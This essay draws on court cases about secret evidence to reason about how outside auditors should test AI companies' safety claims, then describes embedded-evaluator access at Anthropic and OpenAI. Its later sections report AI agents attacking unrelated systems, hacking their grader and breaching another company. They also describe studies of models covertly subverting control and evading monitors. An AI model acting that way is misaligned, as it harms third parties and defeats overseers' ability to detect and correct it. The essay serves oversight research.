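So even a declaration like Mobbs's could be acceptable if Hamdi could answer it. The plurality relied mainly on the protection of an opponent who knew what had happened, since Hamdi knew where he had been in 2001 and could say so. It did not tell the government to give Doumar the interview notes or the other files.

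Souter and Ginsburg would have gone further and released Hamdi unless the government could produce a better justification. A 1971 law forbids the government to imprison a citizen except under an act of Congress, and they thought Congress had not clearly authorised this detention. Souter also declined to endorse the presumption in the government's favour or the suggestion about a military tribunal. His argument, which doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest, was that a branch of government responsible for security will naturally overstate what security requires, so a different branch should strike the balance between security and liberty.

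Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens dissented because they thought the plurality had given Hamdi too little. They believed the government had to prosecute him for treason or another crime, persuade Congress to suspend habeas corpus, or release him. Scalia objected to the plurality designing a procedure for the government. He wrote that a court hearing a habeas petition should decide whether the detention is legal, and not supply the steps the government chose to skip.

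Only Clarence Thomas would have let the detention stand on the procedure Hamdi had already received. He thought the Constitution required only a good-faith decision by the executive, even a mistaken one, and that judges lacked the information and expertise to question it. He quoted a 1948 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that courts cannot "sit in camera in order to be taken into executive confidences" and that decisions about foreign policy involve "large elements of prophecy".

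The remark about prophecy fits Hamdi's case badly, because whether a man joined a Taliban unit in 2001 is a question about the past. Thomas had a stronger argument against the plurality's remedy. A real chance to rebut the evidence would probably mean showing military secrets to a prisoner, who might take them back to the enemy after his release. That serious risk is also a reason to have a judge read the secrets instead, which Thomas opposed as well.

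### What the judges actually read

Nearly two years after Doumar's order, no court had examined the evidence behind the declaration. O'Connor noted that no court had received the full criteria for classifying enemy combatants.

The case then went back to Doumar, who read the sealed documents the government filed in October 2004, three days before Hamdi arrived in Saudi Arabia. After the settlement, Doumar dismissed the petition without ruling on whether the documents showed that Hamdi was an enemy combatant.

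Hamdi is therefore an example of a judge ordering in camera review, but not of such review working. The one review that took place came at the very end, covered files the government had chosen, and did not settle anything.

Hamdi's release doesn't reveal much about the evidence either. The government had claimed the power to hold him until the conflict ended, which O'Connor recognised could mean for the rest of his life, but it released him 15 weeks after her opinion. Officials may have doubted that their evidence would hold up at a hearing. They may also have decided that, after almost three years in custody, he was no longer dangerous or useful enough to justify one.

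### Which reasons apply to a company

None of these judges was writing about companies, so their reasoning applies to an AI developer only by analogy. The constitutional reason doesn't apply, because no constitution gives a frontier developer power over war and voters can't remove its board. A company does have the legal right to make many decisions about its own products, and the law protects its trade secrets. Those rights affect who decides whether to release a model and who may read the company's files, but they are no reason to believe what the company says about its test results.

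The argument for deferring to superior expertise partly applies to AI companies. Wilkinson thought a courtroom was a "poor vantage point" from which to understand a military campaign. Auditors have less of this problem because they can be specialists in testing AI models. But the company will still know things they don't, such as that a broken tool caused a low score one afternoon.

The Fourth Circuit's distinction between what Hamdi did and what that made him is useful for AI audits. What a model wrote during a test is a fact, and auditors can read the transcript as well as the company can. How much those answers would help someone trying to make a biological weapon is partly a prediction, and Jackson's phrase about prophecy fits it much better than it fitted Hamdi. On that question, auditors should listen carefully to the company's biologists and to outside biologists, who may know more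 about how such work goes wrong in a real laboratory. But expertise counts for little unless the expert did the work. Mobbs was summarising other people's records, and a policy adviser who summarises other people's tests is in the same position.

The burden of disclosure is a weaker reason to defer to a company than it was to defer to the army. A company's test records are normally on its own computers, and its witnesses work in its offices. Motz's argument about the records applies directly, because a company that publishes a conclusion about its tests has presumably already gathered the results. Disclosure would still be a burden, because engineers are busy in the weeks before a release and auditors can always ask for more.

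The instruction to try cautious procedures first is a sensible way to limit those costs. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, a model completed 26 of 50 biological tasks, and the company then threw out four of the tasks the model had passed. The auditors could start with the transcripts of those four tasks and of the 15 that the model refused to attempt. Those 19 transcripts would cover the two biggest doubts about the result. The auditors could read the nine wrong answers next, to see whether the company had overlooked badly written tasks among the failures. They might never need the other 22 transcripts, but the company should agree at the start that they can have them, because a cautious first step can become the only one allowed. The appeals court in Hamdi initially asked for the most cautious procedure to be tried first, and less than six months later it allowed nothing else.

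Security risk also applies in part to companies. Thomas worried about a prisoner returning to the enemy with military secrets. A company can reasonably worry, though less seriously, about an auditor who later joins a competitor. Such risks justify secure reading rooms, limits on copying and restrictions on future employment, but they don't make the company's conclusions more likely to be true.

Companies can also benefit from the mistake about undisputed facts. If no outsider has seen a company's tests, the company can truthfully say that nobody has challenged its results. Auditors should give this no weight. They should be just as careful when an outside expert has read only the company's public summary and raised no objection, because the expert, like Hamdi's father, lacked the information needed to object.

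### How far auditors should rely on the company

Auditors have good reason to rely somewhat on the company's judgement. Auditors with three weeks cannot repeat six months of testing. If they overrode the company's staff on every close judgement, they would sometimes replace a better judgement with a worse one. The company also has reasons to get the answer right, since it needs accurate results to choose its safeguards and a disaster could ruin it.

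Too much suspicion could also make the evidence worse. Wilkinson warned that the "specter of hindsight" would haunt decisions on the battlefield. In a company, an engineer who expects outsiders to examine every doubt she records may stop recording them. Where access is voluntary, the company can stop inviting auditors. So perhaps auditors should presume that the company's evidence is sound until they find a reason to think otherwise, roughly as O'Connor allowed courts to do.

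The main argument against deferring to a company is that it profits from a favourable finding. O'Connor cited the general rule that an interest in the outcome disqualifies even an apparently fair judge. People can be biased without lying. Motz had no doubt that the executive had acted in good faith towards Hamdi, but she still wanted better evidence. Souter's argument about security officials also applies here. Staff who have spent a year preparing a model for release will naturally find the arguments for releasing it persuasive.

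Auditors can sometimes detect this kind of bias by looking at many decisions together. Suppose the company's testers made ten close calls about whether to count an answer as correct or discard a task. If each call was equally likely to go either way, and the calls were independent, the chance that all ten would favour the company is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance that at least eight would do so is about 5.5 per cent. Real decisions are rarely that evenly balanced or independent, so a lopsided result doesn't prove bias, but it does give the auditors a good reason to review each call. They can only do this if the company gives them a list of all its close calls, including the ones that didn't affect the result.

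How much auditors rely on the company should also depend on what it found. Reporting that its own model has crossed a danger threshold, and accepting a delay as a result, costs a developer money. Auditors can usually accept such a finding with less checking, although a company may sometimes want investors to believe that its model is alarmingly powerful. A finding that the model is safe enough to sell deserves a much weaker presumption, if any.

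O'Connor's presumption in the government's favor also depended on Hamdi being able to answer it, a condition that AI audits have trouble meeting. Hamdi knew what he had done in Afghanistan. The people who will live with an AI model's effects were not there when the company tested it, so they cannot offer a competing account. If the auditors presume that the company is right, probably nobody else will be able to show that it is wrong. The underlying records therefore matter more in an audit than they did to the plurality in Hamdi, which is a reason for auditors to ask for what Doumar asked for, even though the Supreme Court did not think he needed all of it.

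## What goes wrong when only one side sees the evidence

Other American cases are more informative than Hamdi, which never tested whether a judge reading secret files alone would notice what was wrong with them. In one, the Supreme Court ruled on a secret report that no judge had opened, and the report became public half a century later. In several others, judges did read secret evidence, and how well they did depended heavily on who had chosen the papers and whether anyone was there to argue.

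### The report that no judge opened

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. The crash killed six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The widows of the three civilians sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew members.

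The Secretary of the Air Force objected that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The service's chief lawyer swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security, and offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the papers so he could decide whether they were privileged. When the government refused, he treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000.

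In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court threw out the widows' award. The justices would not leave control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but they also would not let judges automatically demand to see it. If the circumstances show a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone in chambers. A strong need for the evidence justifies questioning the government's claim of secrecy more closely, but no need can override that claim once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The justices doubted the widows' need because the widows had not taken up the offer to question the survivors.

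The Court inferred that a report about this plane might well mention its secret equipment. That was a reasonable guess, but the Court could have tested it by reading the report. The government also weakened its position by offering the survivors as witnesses. If they could explain the crash without giving away secrets, a judge could probably have removed the secret lines from the report and given the widows the rest. Louis Fisher, who wrote a book on the case, also argues that the Court could have sent the report for in camera review.

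The widows' lawyers apparently did question the survivors after the ruling. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award.

### What the report contained

Judith Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash, learned in 2000 that the government had declassified its old accident records, and she ordered the ones about his plane. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003), a commentary from an advocacy group, more than 250 pages of documents attributed the crash to poor maintenance and training. Justice Neil Gorsuch likewise wrote in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) that the accident report contained no state secrets, "only convincing proof of governmental negligence".

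Loether and other relatives asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud. They had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud that was aimed at the court itself and actually deceived it. They lost in the Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States* (2005), largely because of how the judges read the word "its". The Secretary had objected to revealing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". The families thought "its" meant the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned. The judges thought it more naturally meant the bomber, which the report did discuss. On that reading, the Secretary had told the truth. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence the same way as the judges in the 1950s, which weakened the families' argument.

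It is harder to say whether the report held anything worth hiding. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Herring v. United States*, the trial judge thought details of the B-29's faults and the repairs the Air Force had ordered could have endangered national security in the wrong hands. He also thought officials at the time could judge the danger better than anyone could fifty years later. The report named the squadron running the project and revealed that the project needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The Third Circuit listed these details in a footnote without deciding whether they were sensitive.

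*Herring* doesn't show that the Air Force lied, and Gorsuch went further than the judges who had to decide the question. The details of the B-29's engine trouble might well have been useful to a Soviet engineer. But a judge who had the report in 1950 could have asked which details were dangerous and whether the widows needed them, which the Supreme Court couldn't do without the report.

The government may also have had a better reason for secrecy than the military secrets claim that the Supreme Court accepted. Its main argument in 1953 was that departments could withhold any document if they thought the public interest required it. It relied heavily on the need for airmen to speak frankly to accident investigators, and gave military secrets only a few pages. The need for frankness is a respectable reason, and the Court later recognised a privilege for such reports. A judge who had read the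 accident report could have seen which reason applied. Similarly, an AI company might withhold an incident report on the grounds that it could help hackers, but be more worried that its engineers will stop admitting mistakes.

American judges still use the *Reynolds* test but disagree about how closely to scrutinise the government's claims of privilege. In *Zubaydah*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh described the first step as "not demanding" and wanted courts to defer to the government throughout. Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted more scrutiny, noting that the government had invoked the privilege 16 times between 1961 and 1980 but at least 49 times between 2001 and 2021. The count alone does not show whether the increase reflects abuse or a growth in secret programmes after the attacks of 2001.

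### Reading only what the holder chose

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret wiretaps of suspected foreign agents, reads the government's evidence but normally hears only the government's side (ex parte), as a judge does when the police want a search warrant. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

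Page could easily have supplied some of the omitted facts. For several years he had been an approved contact of another government agency, and he had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, including some that the FBI cited against him. The FBI did not tell the court about this relationship. When an agent asked about it before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it described Page as "not a source". The FBI also left out Page's statement to an informant that he had never met Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman, although it relied on a report that the two men were working together with Russia.

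Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the wiretaps, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications lacked sufficient grounds.

The judges who approved the applications were neutral and had clearance to read secret material, so bias and lack of access don't explain the failure. To prevent errors, the FBI required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. This is a good way to catch false statements but a poor way to catch omissions, because agents can support every statement and still leave out a fact that would change a judge's mind.

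A reader can sometimes find omissions by asking for the whole file. The central question in *Bismullah v. Gates* (2007) was whether judges may do that. After *Hamdi*, the military set up tribunals of three officers to decide whether prisoners at Guantanamo were enemy combatants. Another officer, the recorder, collected the reasonably available government information about each prisoner and chose what to show the tribunal, but had to include anything suggesting that the prisoner was not an enemy combatant. The prisoner had no lawyer at the hearing, only a "personal representative", an officer who could read the secret evidence but could not discuss it with him or act as his advocate.

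When prisoners challenged these decisions, the government argued that judges should see only what the tribunal had seen. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held instead that it needed all the information available to the tribunal. It compared the government's proposal to deciding whether a fraction is more than one half by looking only at the numerator. Likewise, if an AI company gives an auditor 12 transcripts in which a model failed to help with a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether the model failed in 12 of 12 tests or 12 of 60.

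*Bismullah* had little chance to work in practice. The D.C. Circuit suspended the order for the extra records while the government appealed. In June 2008 the Supreme Court let Guantanamo prisoners use habeas corpus instead, and in early 2009 the D.C. Circuit ruled that it no longer had jurisdiction over the older kind of challenge.

Habeas corpus put the burden of proof on the government but gave prisoners less access to its files. The D.C. Circuit (2010) described an order in one of these cases that required requests for evidence to be narrow and to explain why they were likely to produce something relevant. Such a rule prevents speculative requests, but it works badly for a lawyer trying to find out what is missing, because the lawyer must describe a document that only the government has seen.

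### Judges who tested the reports

Secret review worked much better for Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur who fled China in 2001 and went to a Uighur camp in Afghanistan. He learned to use a rifle and a pistol there, but said he wanted to fight only the Chinese government. Nobody claimed that he belonged to al-Qaida or the Taliban, or that he had fought Americans.

A military tribunal nevertheless classified him as an enemy combatant in 2004. It reasoned that he was affiliated with a Uighur independence group, that the group was associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban, and that it was engaged in hostilities against the United States or its partners. The evidence for the last two points came mainly from four classified intelligence documents.

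In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the D.C. Circuit found that the government's intelligence documents repeatedly described events as "suspected" or as having "reportedly" happened. The writers almost never identified who had reported or suspected them. Without that information, neither the tribunal nor the judges could tell how reliable the claims were, so the judges ruled that the documents could not justify Parhat's classification as an enemy combatant.

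The government replied that at least three of the documents made some of the same assertions. The D.C. Circuit answered that repetition did not make the assertions true, citing Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, in which a character insists that whatever he says three times is true. Many of the repeated assertions used identical wording, so the later documents might have copied the earlier ones. Parhat's lawyers had also offered substantial support for their argument that key claims came from the Chinese government, which was not an objective source on Uighurs.

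The government also argued that its departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. The judges thought this came "perilously close" to saying that whatever the government says is true. They pointed out that letting someone rebut a presumption is useless if nobody can examine the facts behind it.

The tribunal's experience supports the judges' caution. The tribunal could check only two statements in the documents against outside information, and it questioned one and doubted the truth of the other. Two statements are a tiny, non-random sample, but the result gives little reason to trust the statements that nobody could check.

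The judges needed no military expertise to ask how the writers knew what they claimed. They also had help from Parhat's lawyers, who had permission to read classified evidence. The government relied on an interview report in which another prisoner said he had heard that the Taliban provided the camp. Parhat's lawyers found evidence from a different prisoner's hearing that the camp had existed before the Taliban took power. Parhat's tribunal never saw this evidence, though the recorder should have presented it if it was already available.

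The three officers on the tribunal had read the same intelligence documents in 2004 without an opposing lawyer and ruled against Parhat. They weren't careless, and even urged the military to consider releasing him. Three and a half years later, the appeals court ordered the government to release him, transfer him or hold a new hearing. The judges found the evidence too thin to assess, which is easier than finding it false, so they might have accepted a false report if it had named a plausible source.

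### Trusting the note-taker

In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), another panel of the D.C. Circuit was much more trusting. Pakistani forces had seized Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, near the Afghan border in late 2001. According to an American interview report, Latif said that the Taliban had trained him and stationed him on the front line. Latif countered that he had been looking for treatment for an old head injury, and that the interviewers had misunderstood him or attributed someone else's words to him.

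The trial judge doubted that the report accurately reflected Latif's words and ordered the government to release him. The appeals court overturned the order by two votes to one. One of the three mistakes it found was that the judge had not presumed the report to be an accurate record.

The majority held that judges should presume an official recorded a statement properly, unless there is clear evidence otherwise, but need not presume that the speaker told the truth. In many cases this presumption would make little difference, because a prisoner could still argue that a source had lied or that interrogators had forced a confession. But Latif's whole defence was that the report was inaccurate, and everyone agreed that his detention was lawful if it was accurate, so the presumption mattered a great deal in his case.

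Latif's lawyers objected that officials had written such reports in chaotic conditions, using interpreters, and that the government had then redacted them heavily. The majority replied that these problems were typical of Guantanamo interrogation reports, so accepting the objection would leave the presumption without effect. But if the problems were typical, that seems a better reason to check the reports than to trust them. The majority's argument from comity between branches of government was stronger, since courts presume that many other official records are accurate without studying how clerks produced them.

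The interviewers' original notes make the presumption harder to defend. The government had not produced them at trial, but by the time of the appeal it said it had found them and that they confirmed the report, and Latif's lawyers had received them in some form. A presumption is most useful when the original has disappeared, because a judge who has the original can compare the report with it.

*Latif* and *Parhat* are easier to reconcile than they appear. The reports in *Parhat* relied on sources nobody could identify, whereas the supposed speaker in *Latif* was Latif himself, who could dispute the report (although he declined to testify). But the *Latif* majority told judges to trust that an official had accurately recorded what someone said, which is what Doumar worried about when he asked for Hamdi's complete statements. The equivalent in an AI audit is trusting that an employee has accurately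 summarized a transcript. Auditors might reasonably presume that an automatic log is accurate after testing a few entries, but they have little reason to presume the same of the summary while the company still has the transcript.

### Ways to let someone answer

Sometimes a court can decide a case without relying on the secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The justices upheld the law using only the public record. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this because he thought people should normally see the evidence against them and have a chance to show that it is untrue.

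TikTok still lost, partly because the justices gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do. Public evidence can be enough to assess predictions like these, but it is less likely to be enough to establish how a particular model performed in an unpublished test.

If secret evidence must be used, an itemised index can at least show what the holder is keeping back. The D.C. Circuit required one in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a dispute under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The agency lists each document or passage it wants to withhold, describes it without revealing the secret, and gives a legal reason for withholding it. The requester can then challenge particular entries, and a judge can read the disputed material in camera.

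An AI company could similarly list every test run, including abandoned ones, with the date, the model version and the reason for withholding any results. If the list went from run 14 to run 17, an auditor would know to ask about runs 15 and 16. But the holder writes the index, so it won't reveal a document the holder has overlooked or deliberately left off.

Courts can also allow unclassified substitutes for secret details. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets the government offer a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge compares the substitute with the original and accepts it if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

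Justice Elena Kagan suggested something similar in *Zubaydah*. A Guantanamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison. The government no longer considered his treatment classified, but it objected to confirming which country the prison was in. Kagan would have removed the country from the questions, much as a Senate report had avoided identifying prисon locations by using the names "Detention Site Green" and "Detention Site Blue". The majority dismissed the case instead, noting that 12 of the prisoner's requests included the word "Poland" or "Polish".

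In an AI audit, a company could replace the name of a virus with "agent A" and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged. A biologist might still be able to judge whether the model's advice was sound. But if the soundness of the advice depended on the virus, the substitution would hide what the biologist needed to check, and someone who had read the original would have to point this out.

In the Guantanamo cases, a prisoner's lawyer who passed a background check could read the original classified evidence at a secure site and challenge it in sealed filings. The lawyer could still visit the prisoner but couldn't reveal the classified evidence to him. The government could show certain highly sensitive information to the judges alone, as the D.C. Circuit recalled in *Parhat*. This arrangement gave the prisoner in that case an effective defence, but it works less well when only the prisoner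 can answer the evidence. If a secret witness claims to have seen him at a camp on 3 May, the lawyer may be unable to ask where he was that day without revealing the claim.

British special advocates face tighter limits. Parliament introduced them in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation on security grounds had not had an adequate court review. A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who represents a person's interests in the secret part of their case but is not their lawyer. The two can talk freely until the advocate sees the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with the person, and the government can object. The person can still send the advocate written messages, but has to guess what would be useful.

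In the secret hearing, the advocate can argue that the government should disclose more, cross-examine its witnesses and point out contradictions, but can't easily discover evidence that would refute its case, such as a hospital record proving that the detained person was elsewhere. In *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights recognised this problem and held that the detained person must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

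### A team paid to argue that the claim is false

The Page applications and *Parhat* suggest that neutrality is not enough. A neutral reader wants the right answer but starts with the evidence holder's account and has no particular reason to suspect that something is missing. An opponent has reason to suspect omissions and often knows what to look for.

An AI audit could include an opponent by using two teams. The auditors would decide whether the company's claim was justified, and a smaller group of challengers would argue that it was false. The challengers might include a biologist, a lawyer and someone who had run similar tests at another company. They could work as follows:

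1. The company writes down its exact claim, the threshold it used and the evidence it relies on.
2. Before seeing any secrets, the challengers talk to outside experts and critics. They list the records they would expect a careful company to have.
3. The challengers receive an index of every test and the same files as the auditors.
4. They compare the index with their list and ask for whatever is missing.
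5. They write the strongest honest case against the claim, and the company answers in writing.
6. The auditors rule on each objection and record any that they cannot resolve.

The second step borrows from the British system, where an advocate can speak most freely before reading the secret file. It also keeps the company's filing system from determining what the challengers think to ask for.

In the hypothetical audit, the company discarded four tasks after its model had passed them. Challengers who know such tests would expect the company to have tried out the tasks beforehand. Suppose the index lists no trial, and the company explains that it did run one, on an older model, but hadn't thought it relevant. The trial records contain comments from three biologists on all 50 tasks, and none of them complained about the four discarded ones. The tasks might still be bad, but the company now has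 to explain why nobody noticed until the model passed them. Good auditors might have asked for the trial records too, but they would have been less likely to if the company's file looked complete.

The challengers' pay shouldn't depend on whether the company approves of their work, so someone other than the company should choose them. A fixed fee seems safest, because a bonus for each confirmed error would encourage them to look harder but also to argue for days about trivial errors.

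Even well-paid challengers would miss some things. Suppose that, over many audits, companies leave out 20 important facts, five of which leave no trace in any file. If the auditors find nine of the other 15, they miss 11 in all. If the challengers then find four of the six traceable facts that remain, the total missed falls to seven. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why adding a third team would help very little. It could find at most two more facts, because the other five are known only to people who were there.

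A second team also has drawbacks. More people would handle dangerous information, and answering objections might delay a release. Challengers may exaggerate because their job is to object, and auditors who hear too many weak objections may start to ignore them. It would be reasonable to use a second team only for claims where a mistake could be catastrophic, and to give the challengers a deadline and limit how many objections they can raise.

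The challengers weren't there when the company's staff tested its model. An engineer who watched a test fail for a silly reason, or heard a manager decide not to repeat it, may know something that no index would list. The challengers should therefore be able to interview the people who ran the tests without their managers present, and those who speak candidly need protection from retaliation.

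## How auditors get access to AI companies' evidence

Auditors can interview a company's engineers, or look for tests that are missing from an index, only if the company gives them access. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for deeper access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

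Apollo argues that an auditor who is given only the finished model can't check for several dangers. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by sabotaging its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the people and procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm.

### Amodei's proposal

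Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.

This was the first of three steps in a plan to slow down AI development. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination among governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei considered the evaluators essential to the other steps because a promise to slow down means little if nobody outside the company can check whether it was kept. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to make them follow.

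One of his reasons was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei called them a "fanatically devoted collective", citing an investigation that METR published in August. According to METR's *Updates*, it had already set out in July the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. Apollo argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a final version, because it arose much earlier in development.

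Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported Amodei's commitment on 12 September. The commitment is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw it, and permanent access isn't guaranteed. Three days earlier, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The two decisions don't contradict each other, but they show that Anthropic was choosing who would examine it. The government in Hamdi, by contrast, could appeal against Doumar's orders but could not pick a different judge.

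Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outside evaluators partly answer his objection, since they would at least come from another organisation, but how far they do so depends on the terms of their access. Anthropic published its terms for METR a month after Karpf's piece.

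### What Anthropic gave METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had started work inside the company. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the terms include company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams use. Anthropic encourages its employees to tell the METR team what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks.

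This is a big change from METR's earlier work with Anthropic. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic staff chose the documents and wrote the answers, so METR was in a similar position to a judge reading what one party has filed. A researcher with a company laptop may find a document that nobody thought to send.

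An auditor with the same access as a company's risk team might not see board papers or commercial plans that affect when a model is released. If the auditor found signs of pressure to release early, they would want to check those files, so it would be worth agreeing in advance whether they can.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up any right to block them, as Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also reported. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. (In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company's redaction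 rights were much wider and covered any non-public information.)

Doumar would have let the government redact some intelligence matters before he saw the papers, so he would have had to trust its judgment of what was irrelevant. METR, however, reads before Anthropic redacts the published report, so it knows what the public is missing and can judge whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

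In other ways, METR has less control than a judge. Its team reads Anthropic's files in the company's offices and on its machines, whereas a judge reads classified documents in chambers. A company that supplies the laptops could probably see which files the evaluators open and learn what they suspect before they ask about it.

However, the arrangement makes sense for security, because if METR copied the files to its own computers, attackers would have a second place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR also restricts access among its own staff by using evaluation software that shows researchers transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

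### Who pays

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for any of this. Most of METR's funding comes from foundation and individual donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In August it reported raising commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it doesn't seem to need AI companies' money.

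AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its tests and research. This is less worrying than a fee because it can't be paid out as bonuses. But if a company stopped providing it, METR's work would become more expensive, and without any access METR would have much less to write about.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as Anthropic intends. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

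Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole is big enough to survive losing a client, but Faculty is a much smaller business, and the people who decide how to word a critical finding may work there. Accenture also earns money by helping customers use AI, which gives it a reason to want them to feel comfortable with AI.

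Anthropic named a third evaluator, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. METR mostly studies what AI agents can do on a computer and whether people could lose control of them, so it makes sense to ask someone else whether a model's advice would help a person grow a virus. The Fourth Circuit worried that judges lacked the military's expertise, and a company can avoid that problem by choosing specialists for each subject. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

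### Narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

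In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the access fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive. The main difference is that OpenAI gave particular teams access to particular subjects, whereas Anthropic gave one team roughly the same tools as its own staff.

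The largest of the OpenAI projects for which terms are public belongs to Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", which means a model working covertly against its developer's attempts to align or control it. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
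2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Because the claims are specific, Apollo can find one of them false without deciding whether OpenAI is "safe". The claims also depend on each other. If the fourth is false, a clean record under the third is weak evidence, since models might have attempted subversion without anyone noticing. I would be most interested in the fourth claim, and an auditor with limited time should probably start there.

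Apollo's publication rules at OpenAI are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest.

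Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager cancelled a test because an early result looked bad. Apollo can publish this if it finds a record of the cancellation, but if the manager only gave the order orally, Apollo needs the company to confirm it. This rule guards against an engineer who may be wrong or have a grudge. But it gives OpenAI the most control over unrecorded facts, which are the ones for which interviews are most useful. A court would let the engineer testify and the manager contradict her.

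The other three projects are more specialised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing.

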